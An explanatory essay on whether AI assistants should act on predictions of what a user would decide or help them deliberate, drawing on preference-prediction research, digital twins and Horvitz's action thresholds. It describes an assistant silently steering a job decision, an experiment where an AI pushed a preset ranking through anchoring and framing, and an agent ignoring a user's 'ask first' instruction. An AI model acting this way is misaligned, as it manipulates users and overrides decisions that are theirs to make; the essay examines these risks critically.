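# Acting on a Prediction of What Someone Would Decide, or Helping Them Decide

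## Two ways to help someone who has not yet decided

Someone who knows a person well can help them with a choice either by working out what they would probably decide and acting on it, or by helping them think and leaving the decision to them. Secretaries, doctors and spouses have always done some of both. Software assistants can now do so too, because they hold long records of what their users have bought, written and turned down. Companies already sell personal agents that act on a user's behalf, and designers often treat acting on a prediction as a goal. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (2026), a paper on building such software, defines proactivity as "anticipatory behavior" that addresses a user's needs "without an explicit request". In the paper's example, an agent notices at nine in the evening that a busy researcher's project still lacks some experiments and an executive summary,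 and it postpones the work until the computers are free. The researcher plainly needs those things, which makes this an easier case than one where the missing thing is a decision.

Suppose Maya uses an assistant of this kind. Her coffee is running low, and the assistant is 85% confident that she will reorder her usual bag. In the same week, an employer in another city offers her a job. She has seen the email's subject line but has not yet thought about the offer. The assistant is 85% confident that she will decline, based on her messages, calendar and past replies to recruiters.

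The assistant is equally confident in both predictions, but the consequences of a mistake are very different. If its confidence is well founded, it will still be wrong in about 15 of every 100 cases like these. Maya could lose a job she would have taken if the assistant is wrong about the offer, whereas a mistake about the coffee would only leave her with a bag she did not want.

### Four uses of one prediction

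A prediction does not dictate what anyone does with it. Maya's assistant has at least four options in each case.

| Use of the prediction | The coffee | The job offer |
|---|---|---|
| Act on it | Orders the bag | Writes to the employer and declines |
| Prepare a reversible draft | Puts the bag in the basket but does not pay | Writes a letter of refusal and leaves it unsent |
| Show her the prediction | Tells her she will probably want the usual | Tells her she will probably say no, and how confident it is |
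| Use it silently | Lists her usual coffee first | Picks which facts and questions about the offer to put to her |

Acting on the prediction is *anticipation* in the strict sense. Before Maya decides, the assistant does what it predicts she would decide, as when it orders the coffee.

Drafting is a safe compromise for coffee, since Maya can empty the basket with a tap. Much current engineering aims at this kind of preparation. *Anticipate and Learn* (2026) presents ProAct, an agent that uses idle time to infer what information its user will need next, without waiting for the user to set a task or a schedule. A finished letter of refusal is less safe, because it gives Maya reasons for saying no before she has formed any. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026), a study of how people's dealings with chatbots settle into fixed patterns, warns that having the final say over whether to use an AI's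 output does not by itself give a person control over the action that output carries out.

If the assistant shows Maya the prediction, she can at least argue with it, though hearing it may also sway her.

Silent use is the hardest for Maya to notice. If the assistant expects her to refuse, it could open with the cost of moving and the price of flats, so that refusing seems the obvious conclusion. It could also use the same 85% forecast to find the fact most likely to change her mind and put that first. Maya would see a helpful list either way. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) reports an experiment in which an AI pushed a ranking of the options in a financial decision. The researchers had assigned the ranking beforehand, regardless of the participant's own. The AI used anchoring, compared options selectively, framed the criteria and repeatedly justified the same ranking. That ranking was not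 a forecast of what the participant would choose, so the experiment does not test an assistant like Maya's, but an assistant with a forecast could use the same methods. The paper recommends that the interface continuously display which outcome the agent is advancing, whose objective that outcome serves and which personal details shaped the case for it. An article from Bocconi University argues that users of AI assistants still choose for themselves, but that platforms have power because they control which options they present and in what order.

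### What the prediction is about

The assistant's two forecasts also differ in kind. Maya settled on a coffee preference long ago. She could state it if asked, and the assistant reads it from her record.

Maya has no settled preference about the job offer, so the assistant is predicting the outcome of thinking she hasn't begun. She might start out inclined to refuse, call the person who would be her manager, and find that she wants to accept. An assistant has to choose between acting on a prediction and helping someone decide only when the person hasn't decided yet, because only then is there still something to help with. If the assistant declines on Maya's behalf, she never makes the decision it was predicting, and nobody learns whether the prediction was right.

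An assistant could also aim at what Maya would choose under ideal conditions, with every relevant fact, plenty of time and a clear head. *LLMs as amplifiers, not assistants*, an online essay, proposes building AI systems around predictions of roughly this sort. The system would estimate what its user would have produced "given more time, energy, or resources". If the user asked for a table at a Thai restaurant, the system would predict which restaurant they would have picked after very careful thought. The essay orders such predictions by how far they depart from anything that could really happen. The story a user would write alone in a few hours is near one end. The story the same user would write in a year is further along, followed by what the user would make with a million dollars and a hired team. The user could actually write the first story, so there is a fact about whether that prediction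 is right. That fact becomes less definite as the imagined conditions grow stranger, and the essay admits that nobody can say what an email to one's manager would look like after a year of work on it.

Maya's case has the same range. If the assistant leaves her alone, her actual decision on Friday will show what she would decide by then. But she will never make the choice knowing how both lives turn out, so no actual decision can show what she would choose with that knowledge.

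What Maya would decide can also differ from what she would ideally decide. The assistant might predict that she will decline because moving frightens her, but estimate that a calmer and better informed Maya would accept. If it then accepts in her name, it follows the choice of a hypothetical Maya over the likely choice of the real one. *Internal and External Paternalism*, a philosophy paper, says that someone who overrides another person may be trying to promote what that person's "true or ideal self" would value.

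### Helping her think

*Deliberation* is a person's own weighing of reasons and options before deciding what to do. Reordering coffee involves almost no deliberation. Maya might deliberate by weighing the salary against the distance from her friends, or by asking herself whether she is bored where she is.

*Deliberation support* helps her with that work but leaves the decision to her. The assistant can supply facts and options, ask questions and test her reasons. It could compare rents in the two cities, ask what would have to change for her to say yes, or point out that two of her reasons conflict. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) places this kind of help at its lowest level, where the user is the "operator" who does the planning and much of the deciding, and the agent offers support on demand.

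Not all users want an assistant to stay at that level. *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (2025) explored an AI agent for advance care planning, in which people record the medical treatment they would want if they could no longer speak for themselves. Some participants saw the agent as an "elicitor" that would draw out their values in conversation to help them decide better. Others described a legal proxy that would uphold their earlier wishes when they were absent or when others disagreed. Participants also said they might accept more autonomy from the agent once it had earned their trust over several conversations. Such a proxy speaks for someone who has already deliberated and left instructions, whereas Maya has left no instructions about this job.

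Some evaluators now test whether assistants leave large decisions to the user. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) is a set of tests of how far AI assistants support their users' agency. In one, a user asks the model to make an important life decision, such as whether to quit a job, and says that they will act on the answer. In early trials the models always left the decision to the user, so the designers made the test harder by adding arguments for why the model should decide, such as that the user was under stress. The users in this test ask the model to decide, whereas an assistant that declined Maya's offer would be deciding for her without being asked.

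### Preemption and paternalism

*Preemption* means settling a matter before the person has had the chance to decide it, whether or not the result is what they would have chosen. If the assistant declines the offer on Monday, it preempts Maya, even if she would have declined on Friday. *Paternalism* means replacing a person's judgment with one's own, for their good, in a matter that is theirs to decide. The assistant treats Maya paternalistically if it turns down the job because it considers her a poor judge of careers.

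Paternalism and preempting someone's decision often occur together. Begon's *Recent Work on: Paternalism*, a survey of the philosophical debate, retells a case from the philosopher Daniel Groll. A doctor fears that an unconscious patient will refuse surgery, so the doctor operates before the patient wakes. The patient would have agreed, but Begon still counts the operation as paternalist because the doctor acted out of distrust. The doctor also preempted the patient's decision.

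Maya's assistant can also preempt her without distrusting her judgment. It might decline the offer because it predicts that she would, and because declining now saves her an evening. It is trying only to copy her judgment, and doesn't claim to judge jobs better than she does. Software has no motive in the ordinary sense, but the rule it follows can serve as one. The rule "decline, since she would decline anyway" casts no doubt on Maya's competence, whereas "decline, since flattery goes to her head" does. Even under the first rule, though, she loses the chance to decide.

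Whether it also treats her paternalistically depends on the definition. As Begon reports, Seana Shiffrin requires that the paternalist act on the assumption that their own judgment is superior. Jonathan Quong requires a negative judgment about the other person's ability to manage the situation well, and does not count a blameless lack of information as such a failing. Neither definition covers an assistant that merely copies Maya. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* defines the term more broadly, as interfering with another's liberty or autonomy, without consent, and only because one believes that this will improve the other's welfare or in some way promote their "interests, values, or good". An assistant that declines purely to serve Maya's own values might well meet those conditions. The narrower definitions are more useful for her case because they separate her possible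 complaint that the assistant thought too little of her from her possible complaint that it did not wait for her to decide.

Paternalism can also occur without preemption, so helping someone think can be paternalist too. In one of Shiffrin's examples, a person refuses to help a friend put up shelves because the friend ought to learn carpentry and would not learn it without a push. An assistant that refused to summarise Maya's offer because it thought reading it would do her good would be behaving in the same way. George Tsai, another philosopher whom Begon discusses, argues that even giving someone good reasons can be paternalist when it interrupts their deliberation. If the assistant sends Maya a complete, well-argued case within a minute of the offer's arrival, it has done much of the weighing for her, even though the decision is still hers.

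### The case for each

Two more terms name what a person might lose when an assistant acts before they decide. The first is *authorship*, a person's standing as the one whose own choosing shaped the outcome. Maya has authorship of the refusal if she thinks the offer over and declines it, but not if the assistant declines it for her and she approves when she finds out. In *The Intercepted Self*, Schiller, Signorelli and Stamatiou (2025) ask whether people can fully own an action that an assistant predicted accurately and carried out for them, and whether they would take responsibility or blame the machine if it went wrong.

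*Deskilling* is losing an ability, or never acquiring it, because a tool is used instead. An assistant that intercepts one job offer will not deskill anyone, but if it intercepted Maya's offers for ten years, she might become a poor judge of which work would suit her. A user who had such an assistant from the age of eighteen might never learn to judge this well.

The argument for anticipating someone's decision is that time and attention are scarce. Schiller and colleagues describe how people going to a meeting now check a calendar, search their email for the address and paste it into a map, and can get distracted at every step. An assistant that told them when to leave would spare them all of this. When a prediction is right, Maya gets the outcome she would have reached anyway and keeps her evening, and over a year of small choices she could keep many evenings. Asking her also has drawbacks.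 If she has said that she doesn't want to think about coffee, an assistant that keeps asking her about it shows her little respect. An offer with a deadline can also expire before she responds.

The argument against acting on the prediction grants that it may be right. If Maya had spent the week considering the offer and then declined, she might have learned what would tempt her away, and told the employer to ask again in two years. Sunstein (2014), in *Choosing Not to Choose*, accepts that people may reasonably want others to choose for them, but gives learning and developing one's own preferences and values as reasons to choose actively. Deciding for herself would also have given Maya the final say. Enoch, in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, calls this sovereignty and distinguishes it from non-alienation, which means being treated in line with one's own deep commitments.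 Many people seem uneasy about help that comes too early. Sunstein found that most people rejected "predictive shopping", in which a forecast from past purchases replaces the customer's own choice. In the two studies of *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening* (2025), anticipatory help made people feel more threatened and less inclined to adopt the tool. Such reactions may fade as people get used to the technology, but neither disliking being second-guessed nor getting used to it would prove whether anything of value had been lost.

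## How a person's decision is predicted, and how often the prediction is right

Much of the research on predicting one person's decisions comes from medicine, because doctors often treat patients who cannot decide for themselves. Hospitals usually ask a relative for a *substituted judgment*, which means choosing as the patient would have chosen. To test how well relatives do this, researchers describe a hypothetical illness to someone who can still decide, ask whether that person would want treatment, and separately ask the relative to guess the answer. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler pooled such studies in a 2006 review, which covered 151 scenarios and 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates (the people who would decide for them). The surrogates guessed correctly 68% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from tossing a coin on a yes-or-no question.

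Software might do better. Researchers have proposed or built several kinds, which differ mainly in what they use as evidence about the person.

### Statistics on similar people

One method predicts a person's decision from what similar people want. Rid and Wendler (2014), in *Treatment Decision Making for Incapacitated Patients*, describe how to build a Patient Preference Predictor this way. It would start with a survey of a representative sample of adults. Respondents would answer about 80 questions about themselves, including their age, education, religion, quality of life and experience of illness. They would then consider 10 to 20 medical scenarios, each specifying how impaired the patient is, how burdensome the treatment would be, and the likelihood and duration of each possible outcome. For each scenario, they would say whether they wanted the treatment and how strongly they felt about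 it.

Statisticians would use the answers to fit a model that weights each characteristic based on how strongly it is associated with wanting or refusing treatment. A clinician would then enter a patient's characteristics. In one of Rid and Wendler's examples, a 57-year-old woman with a college education is unconscious after a head injury and has less than a 1% chance of ever again being able to reason, remember and communicate. The model would use what people like her said they would want in similar circumstances to estimate how likely she is to want treatment.

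In a study of 401 patients and the surrogates they had chosen, the average person's preferences predicted what each patient wanted as accurately as the surrogate did. Rid and Wendler expected that predictions would be more accurate than either if they also used the patient's individual characteristics.

Starke and colleagues later built a working predictor, which the Institute of the History and Ethics in Medicine's *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) describes as the first to use machine learning. They used data on 1,811 Swiss participants in a European survey of health and ageing to predict whether each person would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. One model used demographic data, another used information that health records would probably contain, and a third added richer information about personal preferences. They repeatedly trained each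 model on four-fifths of the data and tested it on the rest. The best result was 70.6%, and all three models predicted participants' wishes better than the participants' partners did.

The 70.6% is only slightly above the 68% in the 2006 review, and the two figures are not strictly comparable because the review averaged over many treatments and this study covered one. The comparison with partners is fairer, since the partners and the models were predicting the same people's wishes. How good 70.6% is also depends on how divided people are. If 65% of a group want resuscitation, always predicting "yes" will be right 65% of the time without using any information about individuals.

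Better statistics would not remove every source of error. Relatives often have to supply the patient's characteristics, but Rid and Wendler note that relatives may not know, for example, how much the patient feared suffering. People who avoid thinking about death may also refuse the survey, and they are the least likely to have left instructions.

A version for Maya would compare her with people of her age, occupation and salary who had received similar offers. If 85% of them declined, it would predict with 85% confidence that she will decline. It would give the same forecast for anyone who matched her on those characteristics.

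### A language model given a long interview

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, instead based their predictions on what people say about themselves. An AI interviewer spoke with each of 1,052 American adults for about two hours. It followed a script that sociologists had written for another project, which began by asking for the participant's life story, and added its own follow-up questions. Participants spoke about 6,500 words on average. To predict someone's answer to a new question, the researchers gave a language model the full interview transcript and the question, and told it to imitate the person.

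Each participant also answered 177 questions from the General Social Survey, an American survey of attitudes and circumstances, and answered them again two weeks later. The model correctly predicted the participant's original answer 68.85% of the time. Random guessing would have been right about 27% of the time, since the questions had 3.7 options on average.

The paper's headline figure is 85%, because Park and colleagues divided the model's accuracy by participants' own consistency. When participants took the survey again, they repeated their original answers 81.25% of the time. The calculation is therefore:

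68.85 ÷ 81.25 ≈ 0.85

If a typical participant answered 100 questions again after two weeks, about 81 of the answers would be the same. The model would get about 69 of the 100 right, which is 85% as many.

Dividing makes sense because, if people waver on a question, some of the model's errors come from their wavering and not from weakness in the method. But all of the errors matter to anyone who acts on the predictions. Maya's assistant should be wrong in about 15 cases out of 100, whereas the model that scored 85% on Park and colleagues' measure was wrong in about 31.

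A model can predict a person's answers more accurately than the person repeats them. Suppose that Maya has an 80% chance of answering "yes" to a question on any given day, whatever she answered before. She will give the same answer on two different days 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 for two yeses, plus 0.2 × 0.2 for two noes), but a model that always predicts "yes" will be right 80% of the time. The model in the study was more accurate than participants were consistent on some questions. For example, it predicted their marital status correctly 97% of the time, slightly more often than they gave the same answer twice. It did much worse on many opinions, and predicted views on the death penalty correctly only 67% of the time.

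Park and colleagues revised the paper in 2026. They used a newer language model, Claude Opus 5.5, and dropped 27 survey questions that were too similar to questions in the interview. On the remaining 150, participants repeated their own answers 79.5% of the time.

| Method of prediction | Matched the participant's answer | Divided by 79.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Language model given demographic facts and political leaning | 60.4% | 76% |
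| Language model given the interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Decision trees trained on other participants' answers | 72.6% | 91% |
| Language model given the interview and the person's other survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| Smaller language model given the same material, after further training on other participants' answers | 75.2% | 95% |

The decision trees are a modern form of statistics on similar people. For each question, they used data from about 840 other participants to predict a person's answer from their demographic details and other survey answers. They matched the best result from prompting a language model, but they needed hundreds of other people's answers to the same question, whereas the prompted model needed only material from the person. That is an advantage for questions that nobody has asked hundreds of people, such as whether to take a particular job in a particular city.

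Three of the authors co-founded Simile, a company that develops AI simulations of human behaviour, after they had designed the study and collected its data.

### A model trained on the person's own writing

Few people will sit through a two-hour interview, but many have years of emails, posts and purchase records. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) proposes a system, called the P4, that would learn from such records.

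Its builders would first collect text by or about the patient, with permission. This could include emails, blog posts, past treatment decisions, transcripts of conversations with doctors and, ideally, the patient's answers to questions about treatment. They would then *fine-tune* a language model on this text, which means training an existing model further on a small, specialised collection. The model keeps its general command of language, but its output resembles the new text more closely. Builders could give health records more weight than shopping history by training the model on them more times. When a decision arose, doctors and relatives would query the model. It would predict which treatment the patient would prefer, how much the patient would want the family involved, and how certain and strong those preferences were.

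The P4 was only a proposal in 2024. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) reported that they were still working on a detailed prototype. They cite the results of Starke's and Park's teams as signs that the P4 could work. This evidence is indirect because neither team fine-tuned a model on one person's writing.

Critics doubt that fine-tuning a model on a patient's writing would add anything. In *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, Marchegiani (2026) argues that if the patient has written something relevant to the decision, doctors and relatives would do better to read it themselves, because fine-tuning strips out when the patient wrote it, to whom, and whether it was a joke. Marchegiani suggests using AI to find such passages and show them word for word. Marchegiani also argues that if the patient has written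 nothing relevant, the model falls back on general patterns from its original training, but its answer will still sound like the patient. An assistant trained on Maya's emails might likewise write a refusal in her tone, with no real evidence that she would refuse.

The interview data suggest that many cases fall in between. In their 2026 analysis, Park and colleagues found that interviews stated the answer to only about one in ten of a person's survey questions, but implied it for roughly another three in ten. For example, one participant had been on disability for about 17 years, so presumably had no supervisor at work. Even where the interview neither stated nor clearly implied the answer, a model given the interview did five percentage points better than one given only demographic facts, so a model can learn something useful from material that does not settle the question. Interviews stated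 or implied the answer to 70% of questions about facts and behaviour, but to only 24% of questions about social and moral attitudes, which would matter most for a hard choice.

Testing a predictor on the patients it is meant for is nearly impossible. A patient who dies cannot confirm the prediction, and one who recovers may no longer want what they wanted before. Earp and colleagues therefore recommend testing the P4 on people who can still decide, which is how researchers test relatives' predictions.

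### Predicting one person or an average

In this field, a *digital twin* is a language model given information about a real person so that it can answer as that person would. Companies want twins mainly for market research, where it may be enough to predict the average customer's answers correctly, but an assistant that acts for Maya has to predict Maya's own decisions correctly.

Olivier Toubia's group at Columbia University has tested both. It began with *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a public dataset of over 2,000 Americans' answers to more than 500 questions. In a first test, twins built from these answers reached 72% accuracy, or 88% after division by people's own consistency, which the researchers measured by having participants repeat 17 tasks in the last round of data collection. According to *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026), 16 of those tasks were classic experiments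 on biases in judgment. Language models' training data may well include descriptions of famous experiments, which would make the twins look better than they are.

The group therefore ran 19 new studies, reported in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025), in which members of the same panel and their twins answered the same questions. The studies measured 164 outcomes, such as attitudes to hiring algorithms and the likelihood of applying for a particular job. The researchers scored each twin by taking the gap between its answer and the person's, as a share of the scale's range, and subtracting it from 1. On a scale from 1 to 7, a twin that answered 6 when the person answered 5 would score 0.833 (1 − 1/6).

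Twins with all of a person's data, including hundreds of their answers, scored 0.748 on average. Twins with only 14 demographic facts scored 0.746, and the difference was not statistically significant. A model with no information about the person scored 0.734, and random answers scored 0.629.

The extra data did more to help the twins reflect how people differ from one another. Peng and colleagues measured the correlation between people's answers and their twins', where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. It was 0.20 with all the data and 0.145 with demographic facts alone. To explain how correlation can rise while accuracy hardly changes, they imagine two similar people who rate their sense of lacking control at 2 and 4 out of 7. Twins built from demographic facts might answer 3 for both. Twins with all the data might answer 3 and 5, which puts the two people in the right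 order but is still one point off for each. Such twins could help a company decide which of two customers to approach first, but they would be little help to an assistant trying to predict what either customer would do.

The twins' averages also missed the human average by about a third of a standard deviation, an error similar to that of a survey of only ten people. In their 2026 revision, Park and colleagues simulated five experiments, and the model exaggerated the effects by a median factor of 4.9, even with interviews and surveys to draw on.

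These results look much worse than Park's 85%, partly because the two teams measured different things. Park and colleagues' correlations compare one person's answers across several questions, and a model can do well on that measure by predicting which questions tend to get high answers from everyone. In five games played for money, the interview-based model's correlation with participants was 0.48 on this measure. It was only 0.11 within a single game, where the model had to predict which participants would give more than others. Participants' own choices two weeks apart had a correlation of 0.44 within a single game.

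The questions also differed. The General Social Survey asks many related questions, so a person's answers to some are good evidence about the others, whereas Peng and colleagues asked about new subjects. The personal data may partly limit accuracy, because a conventional statistical model that learned from up to 650 other people's answers to each new question still stayed below a correlation of 0.29.

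Better models and more detailed information about a person seem to improve predictions in familiar settings. Park and colleagues repeated one of the Columbia group's tests with Claude Opus 5.5. When the model had only demographic facts, it agreed with the person it was imitating 61% of the time and with a generic model 75% of the time. With interviews and surveys, it agreed with the person 73% of the time and with the generic model 64%. But *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026), a benchmark that uses two large surveys, found that no language model beat its baseline at predicting individuals' answers. On the World Values Survey, which covers many countries, every model did worse than the baseline.

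### Where predictions fail

Almost all of these figures concern answers to questionnaires. *Identity from the Outside* (2026), a paper on AI copies of personalities, calls the 85% result the strongest evidence available but points out that it covers only questionnaires and set tasks. An answer that someone ticks in a few seconds is not a decision they have thought through. Rid and Wendler therefore wanted their survey to inform respondents and alert them to common biases, so that it would record considered preferences. Asking people the same question two weeks later shows only whether they repeat a quick answer. Maya might say twice in a survey that she would never move for work, and still accept the job after visiting the city.

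Real stakes make prediction harder too. In the games for money, interviews and surveys did not improve the model's predictions, which were no closer to participants' choices than predicting the average choice for everyone. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal how people see themselves, but not how they act when money or reputation is involved.

An assistant has little evidence for predicting a choice that a person rarely makes. Maya has reordered coffee dozens of times, and each order is evidence about the next, but she may get only three or four serious job offers in her life. Her past replies to recruiters were mostly answers to worse offers, so they show how she responds to messages she barely considers. If the assistant has no more relevant evidence, it has to rely on similar people or on its general training, even if its explanation includes personal details about her.

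Predictions also tend to be wrong when a person departs from habit. Suppose Maya has turned down 17 of the last 20 recruiters who wrote to her. A rule that always predicts "decline" would have been right 85% of the time, but acting on it would have meant turning down all three jobs that interested her.

Language models often drift towards a similar rule. The twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes that Peng and colleagues measured, and on average they were closer to the answers of a model with no personal information than to those of the people they were imitating. In the games for money, the specially trained model in Park and colleagues' revision achieved the smallest average error of any model by predicting nearly the same choice for everyone. On the survey, though, when interviews and surveys led the prompted model away from the generic answer, it matched the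 person 67% of the time. These tests compare people with one another, not with their own past, so they are only indirect evidence of what would happen if Maya acted differently than she had before.

An assistant could guard against some of these errors if its confidence indicated when it was likely to be wrong. Its confidence is *calibrated* if predictions it makes with 85% confidence are right about 85% of the time. Park and colleagues found that their model's stated probabilities were well calibrated on the survey questions. But calibration alone does not make a forecast useful. Probabilities the model based only on demographic facts were also well calibrated, but hardly more informative than the share of the whole sample that gave each answer.

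A model that is well calibrated on one set of questions may not be on another. *Can Model Answer Probabilities Represent Survey Populations?* (2026) compared a model's probabilities with the shares of people who gave each answer. Some were close, but the model was off by 13 percentage points on having a retirement account, 16 on an opinion about public education and nearly 24 on a question about parenting. Getting the same answer from a model twice doesn't show that the answer is right, either. Park and colleagues' interview-based model gave the same survey answer 96% of the time when they ran it twice, but it matched the participants only 69% of the time.

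Comparing many similar predictions with what the person decided can show whether an assistant's confidence is justified. Preferably, the person shouldn't see the prediction before deciding, since they may just accept it. A few months of coffee orders would begin to show whether predictions made with 85% confidence are right about 85% of the time. Maya will probably never receive 20 comparable job offers, and even that many would leave a margin of error of about 16 percentage points on an 85% success rate.

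## When acting on a prediction is worth it

Whether 85% confidence is high enough depends on how much a correct guess would help Maya and how much a wrong one would harm her. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research gave a rule for weighing the two and applied it to LookOut, a program that worked with the email software Outlook. When someone opened an email, LookOut estimated the probability that they would want to schedule something or check their calendar. It then did nothing, asked the reader, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment for them to edit.

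### The action threshold

The rule compares four outcomes, since the person either wants the action or doesn't, and the assistant either acts or does nothing. Let B be the gain from acting, compared with doing nothing, when the person wants the action. Let C be the loss from acting, compared with doing nothing, when they don't. If p is the probability that they want it, the expected value of acting is:

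pB − (1 − p)C

The assistant should act when this is above zero. Setting it equal to zero and solving for p gives the *action threshold*, the confidence above which acting has a higher expected value than waiting:

p* = C / (B + C)

The threshold depends only on the ratio of C to B, so both can be measured in any unit as long as it is the same one. If the harm from a wrong action equals the benefit from a right one, the threshold is 0.5. If the harm is nine times the benefit, the threshold is 0.9.

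Suppose that automatically ordering a bag of coffee saves Maya one unit of trouble when she wants it and causes her four when she doesn't, because she has to send it back. Ordering is worth it if the probability that she wants the bag is above 4 / (1 + 4) = 0.80. The assistant is 85% confident that she does, so it orders. Over 100 such occasions, ordering would save her 85 units of trouble and cause her 60.

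For the job offer, suppose a correct refusal also saves her one unit, here an evening, but losing a job she would have taken is as bad for her as losing 99 evenings. The threshold is now 99 / (1 + 99) = 0.99, so the assistant should not decline. Over 100 such offers, the 85 correct refusals would save her 85 evenings, but the 15 wrong ones would lose her the equivalent of 1,485.

LookOut came with defaults for these values, but users could enter their own or set the thresholds directly. Setting a threshold also implies a ratio between the values, so a user who lets an assistant act only when it is at least 95% confident is treating a wrong action as 19 times as bad as a right one is good.

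The values also change with circumstances. Horvitz points out that unwanted help is worse when someone is deep in another task, which raises the threshold, and that going without help is worse when they are in a hurry, which lowers it. In a study of 30 people, *Foundations of Proactive Agents* found that timing had a large effect. Participants were willing to accept help in only 26.7% of cases when it was correct but competed with work in progress, compared with 97.8% when the agent worked during their off hours and they would have to correct the result the next morning.

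Designers can also lower C. When LookOut could not identify the day an email referred to, it displayed the most likely week, so even a poor guess left the reader close to the right date. If free cancellation at Maya's coffee shop lowered C from 4 to 2, the threshold would fall from 0.80 to 0.67.

The rule compares acting now with not acting at all, but an assistant can usually act later. *Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such systems, therefore counts the chance to act later as part of the value of staying silent. If it is Monday and the offer is open until Friday, Maya's assistant loses almost nothing by waiting for her to read it. A deadline makes waiting riskier, but mostly if she would have accepted. If she would have declined, she loses little more than the chance to do so politely when the offer lapses. The deadline therefore gives the assistant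 good reason to alert her but little reason to decline on her behalf.

### Asking first

Horvitz extends the rule to cover asking, whose value depends on whether the person wants the action. Asking is usually somewhat worse than acting if they want it, because it takes up their time, but much better if they don't. The assistant therefore has two thresholds. It waits below the lower one, asks between them and acts above the upper one.

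Suppose a question takes q units of Maya's attention, she knows the answer, and the assistant does what she tells it. Asking is then worth pB − q. It is better than waiting when p is above q/B, and better than acting without asking when p is below 1 − q/C.

| Case | Wait | Ask | Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee, if a question costs 0.1 | Below 0.10 | 0.10 to 0.975 | Above 0.975 |
| Coffee, if a question costs 0.7 | Below 0.70 | 0.70 to 0.825 | Above 0.825 |
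| Job offer, if a question costs 0.1 | Below 0.10 | 0.10 to 0.999 | Above 0.999 |

If questions bother Maya very little, the assistant should ask even about the coffee. At 85% confidence, it should order without asking only if a question would bother her by more than 0.6 units, the expected harm from a wrong order (0.15 × 4). That is possible if she finds a message about coffee nearly as tiresome as placing the order herself.

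One weakness of the calculation for the job offer is that it assumes Maya has an answer to give. Horvitz's probability concerns a goal that the person already has. For example, someone who opens an email about lunch on Tuesday usually knows whether they want their calendar. But Maya has not yet formed a goal about the job. If the assistant asks "Shall I decline?", she may give a hasty answer that is no more reliable than the prediction, or she may start thinking seriously and spend an evening on it.

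### Adding the value of deciding

So far the rule gives no weight to whether Maya makes the decision herself. Let V be the value to her of doing so, which she loses whenever the assistant acts, even if it guesses correctly. The expected value of acting becomes pB − (1 − p)C − V, and the threshold becomes:

p* = (C + V) / (B + C)

If deciding about coffee herself is worth 0.1 to Maya (V = 0.1), the threshold rises from 0.80 to 0.82, so the assistant still orders at 85% confidence. If V is above 0.25, the threshold is above 0.85 and the assistant should not order. For the job offer, a V of 0.5 raises the threshold from 0.99 to 0.995.

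If V is greater than B, the threshold is above 1, so even a perfect prediction doesn't justify acting. When the assistant is certain to be right, C no longer matters, and acting gives the person B but takes away V. If Maya would rather spend an evening making up her own mind about the job than have the evening free, the assistant makes her worse off by declining it for her, even if she would certainly have declined.

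People can therefore agree about how accurate an assistant is and still disagree about what it should do. If V is small, the assistant should make more decisions each time its predictions improve. If V is greater than B for important decisions, the assistant should not make those decisions, however accurate its predictions become. V also gives the assistant more reason to ask Maya, since a question leaves the decision with her. Even an assistant that is certain of her answer should ask if the burden of being asked is less than V.

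This reasoning holds only if V can be traded against the other terms, so that enough saved time would make up for not having decided. That seems reasonable for coffee, but Maya may think that no number of free evenings would entitle an assistant to turn down a job for her. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon gives several distinct reasons for valuing a choice, and a single number may not capture them all. If she would not trade away the final say for any benefit, giving V a very large value misdescribes her view, because a large enough benefit could still outweigh it. The assistant should instead require her permission, and use the formula only for decisions she has handed over.

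### How much people value choosing

Economists have tried to measure V using games played for money. In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014) let participants keep a decision or hand it to someone else. Most participants valued keeping it beyond any effect on their earnings. In *The Control Premium*, Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014) had participants bet on either themselves or a partner to answer a quiz question correctly. Participants bet on themselves more often than their own estimates of who would be right justified, giving up some expected earnings to stay in control.

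These results suggest that V is often above zero even when a decision has little personal meaning. They don't show how large V is for a job offer, where a person's choice also shapes their life.

*Foundations of Proactive Agents* provides more direct evidence about assistants. Its 30 participants read records of a simulated week and rated their trust in the agent on a five-point scale. In one record, a user told the agent always to ask before adding a language review session to the calendar. The agent asked on Day 2, but on Day 4 it added a suitable session to a free slot without asking. Across the records, trust fell by an average of 1.86 points when an agent stopped following the user's preference about how much to do without asking, even though its work was still correct. Trust rose by only 1.27 points when an agent began following the preference again. When an agent followed the preference,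 ignored it and then followed it again, average trust started at 4.43 and ended at 3.43.

The fall in trust is an imperfect measure of V. The user had given an explicit instruction, so participants may have been reacting more to the agent's disobedience than to the loss of a choice. They were also reading about someone else's calendar.

Choosing can also be a burden, in which case V is negative. If being spared the decision is worth 0.5 to Maya, the coffee threshold falls from 0.80 to 0.70, but the job threshold falls only from 0.99 to 0.985. For an assistant to be justified in declining the job for her at 85% confidence, avoiding the decision would have to be worth more than 14 free evenings to her. A dislike of choosing is therefore a much better reason for an assistant to handle small matters than large ones.

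Research on *choice overload*, the idea that too many options make people less satisfied or less likely to choose at all, gives only limited support to the view that choosing is a burden. *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* (Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd, 2010) pooled the available experiments and found an average effect close to zero, though results varied widely. A later meta-analysis, *Choice Overload* (Chernev, Böckenholt and Goodman, 2015), found that overload was more likely when the options were complex, the task was difficult or people were unsure what they wanted. Maya may well be unsure what she wants, but she has only two options. When someone does have too many, an assistant can shorten the list and still leave the choice to them.

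### Permission as a hard limit

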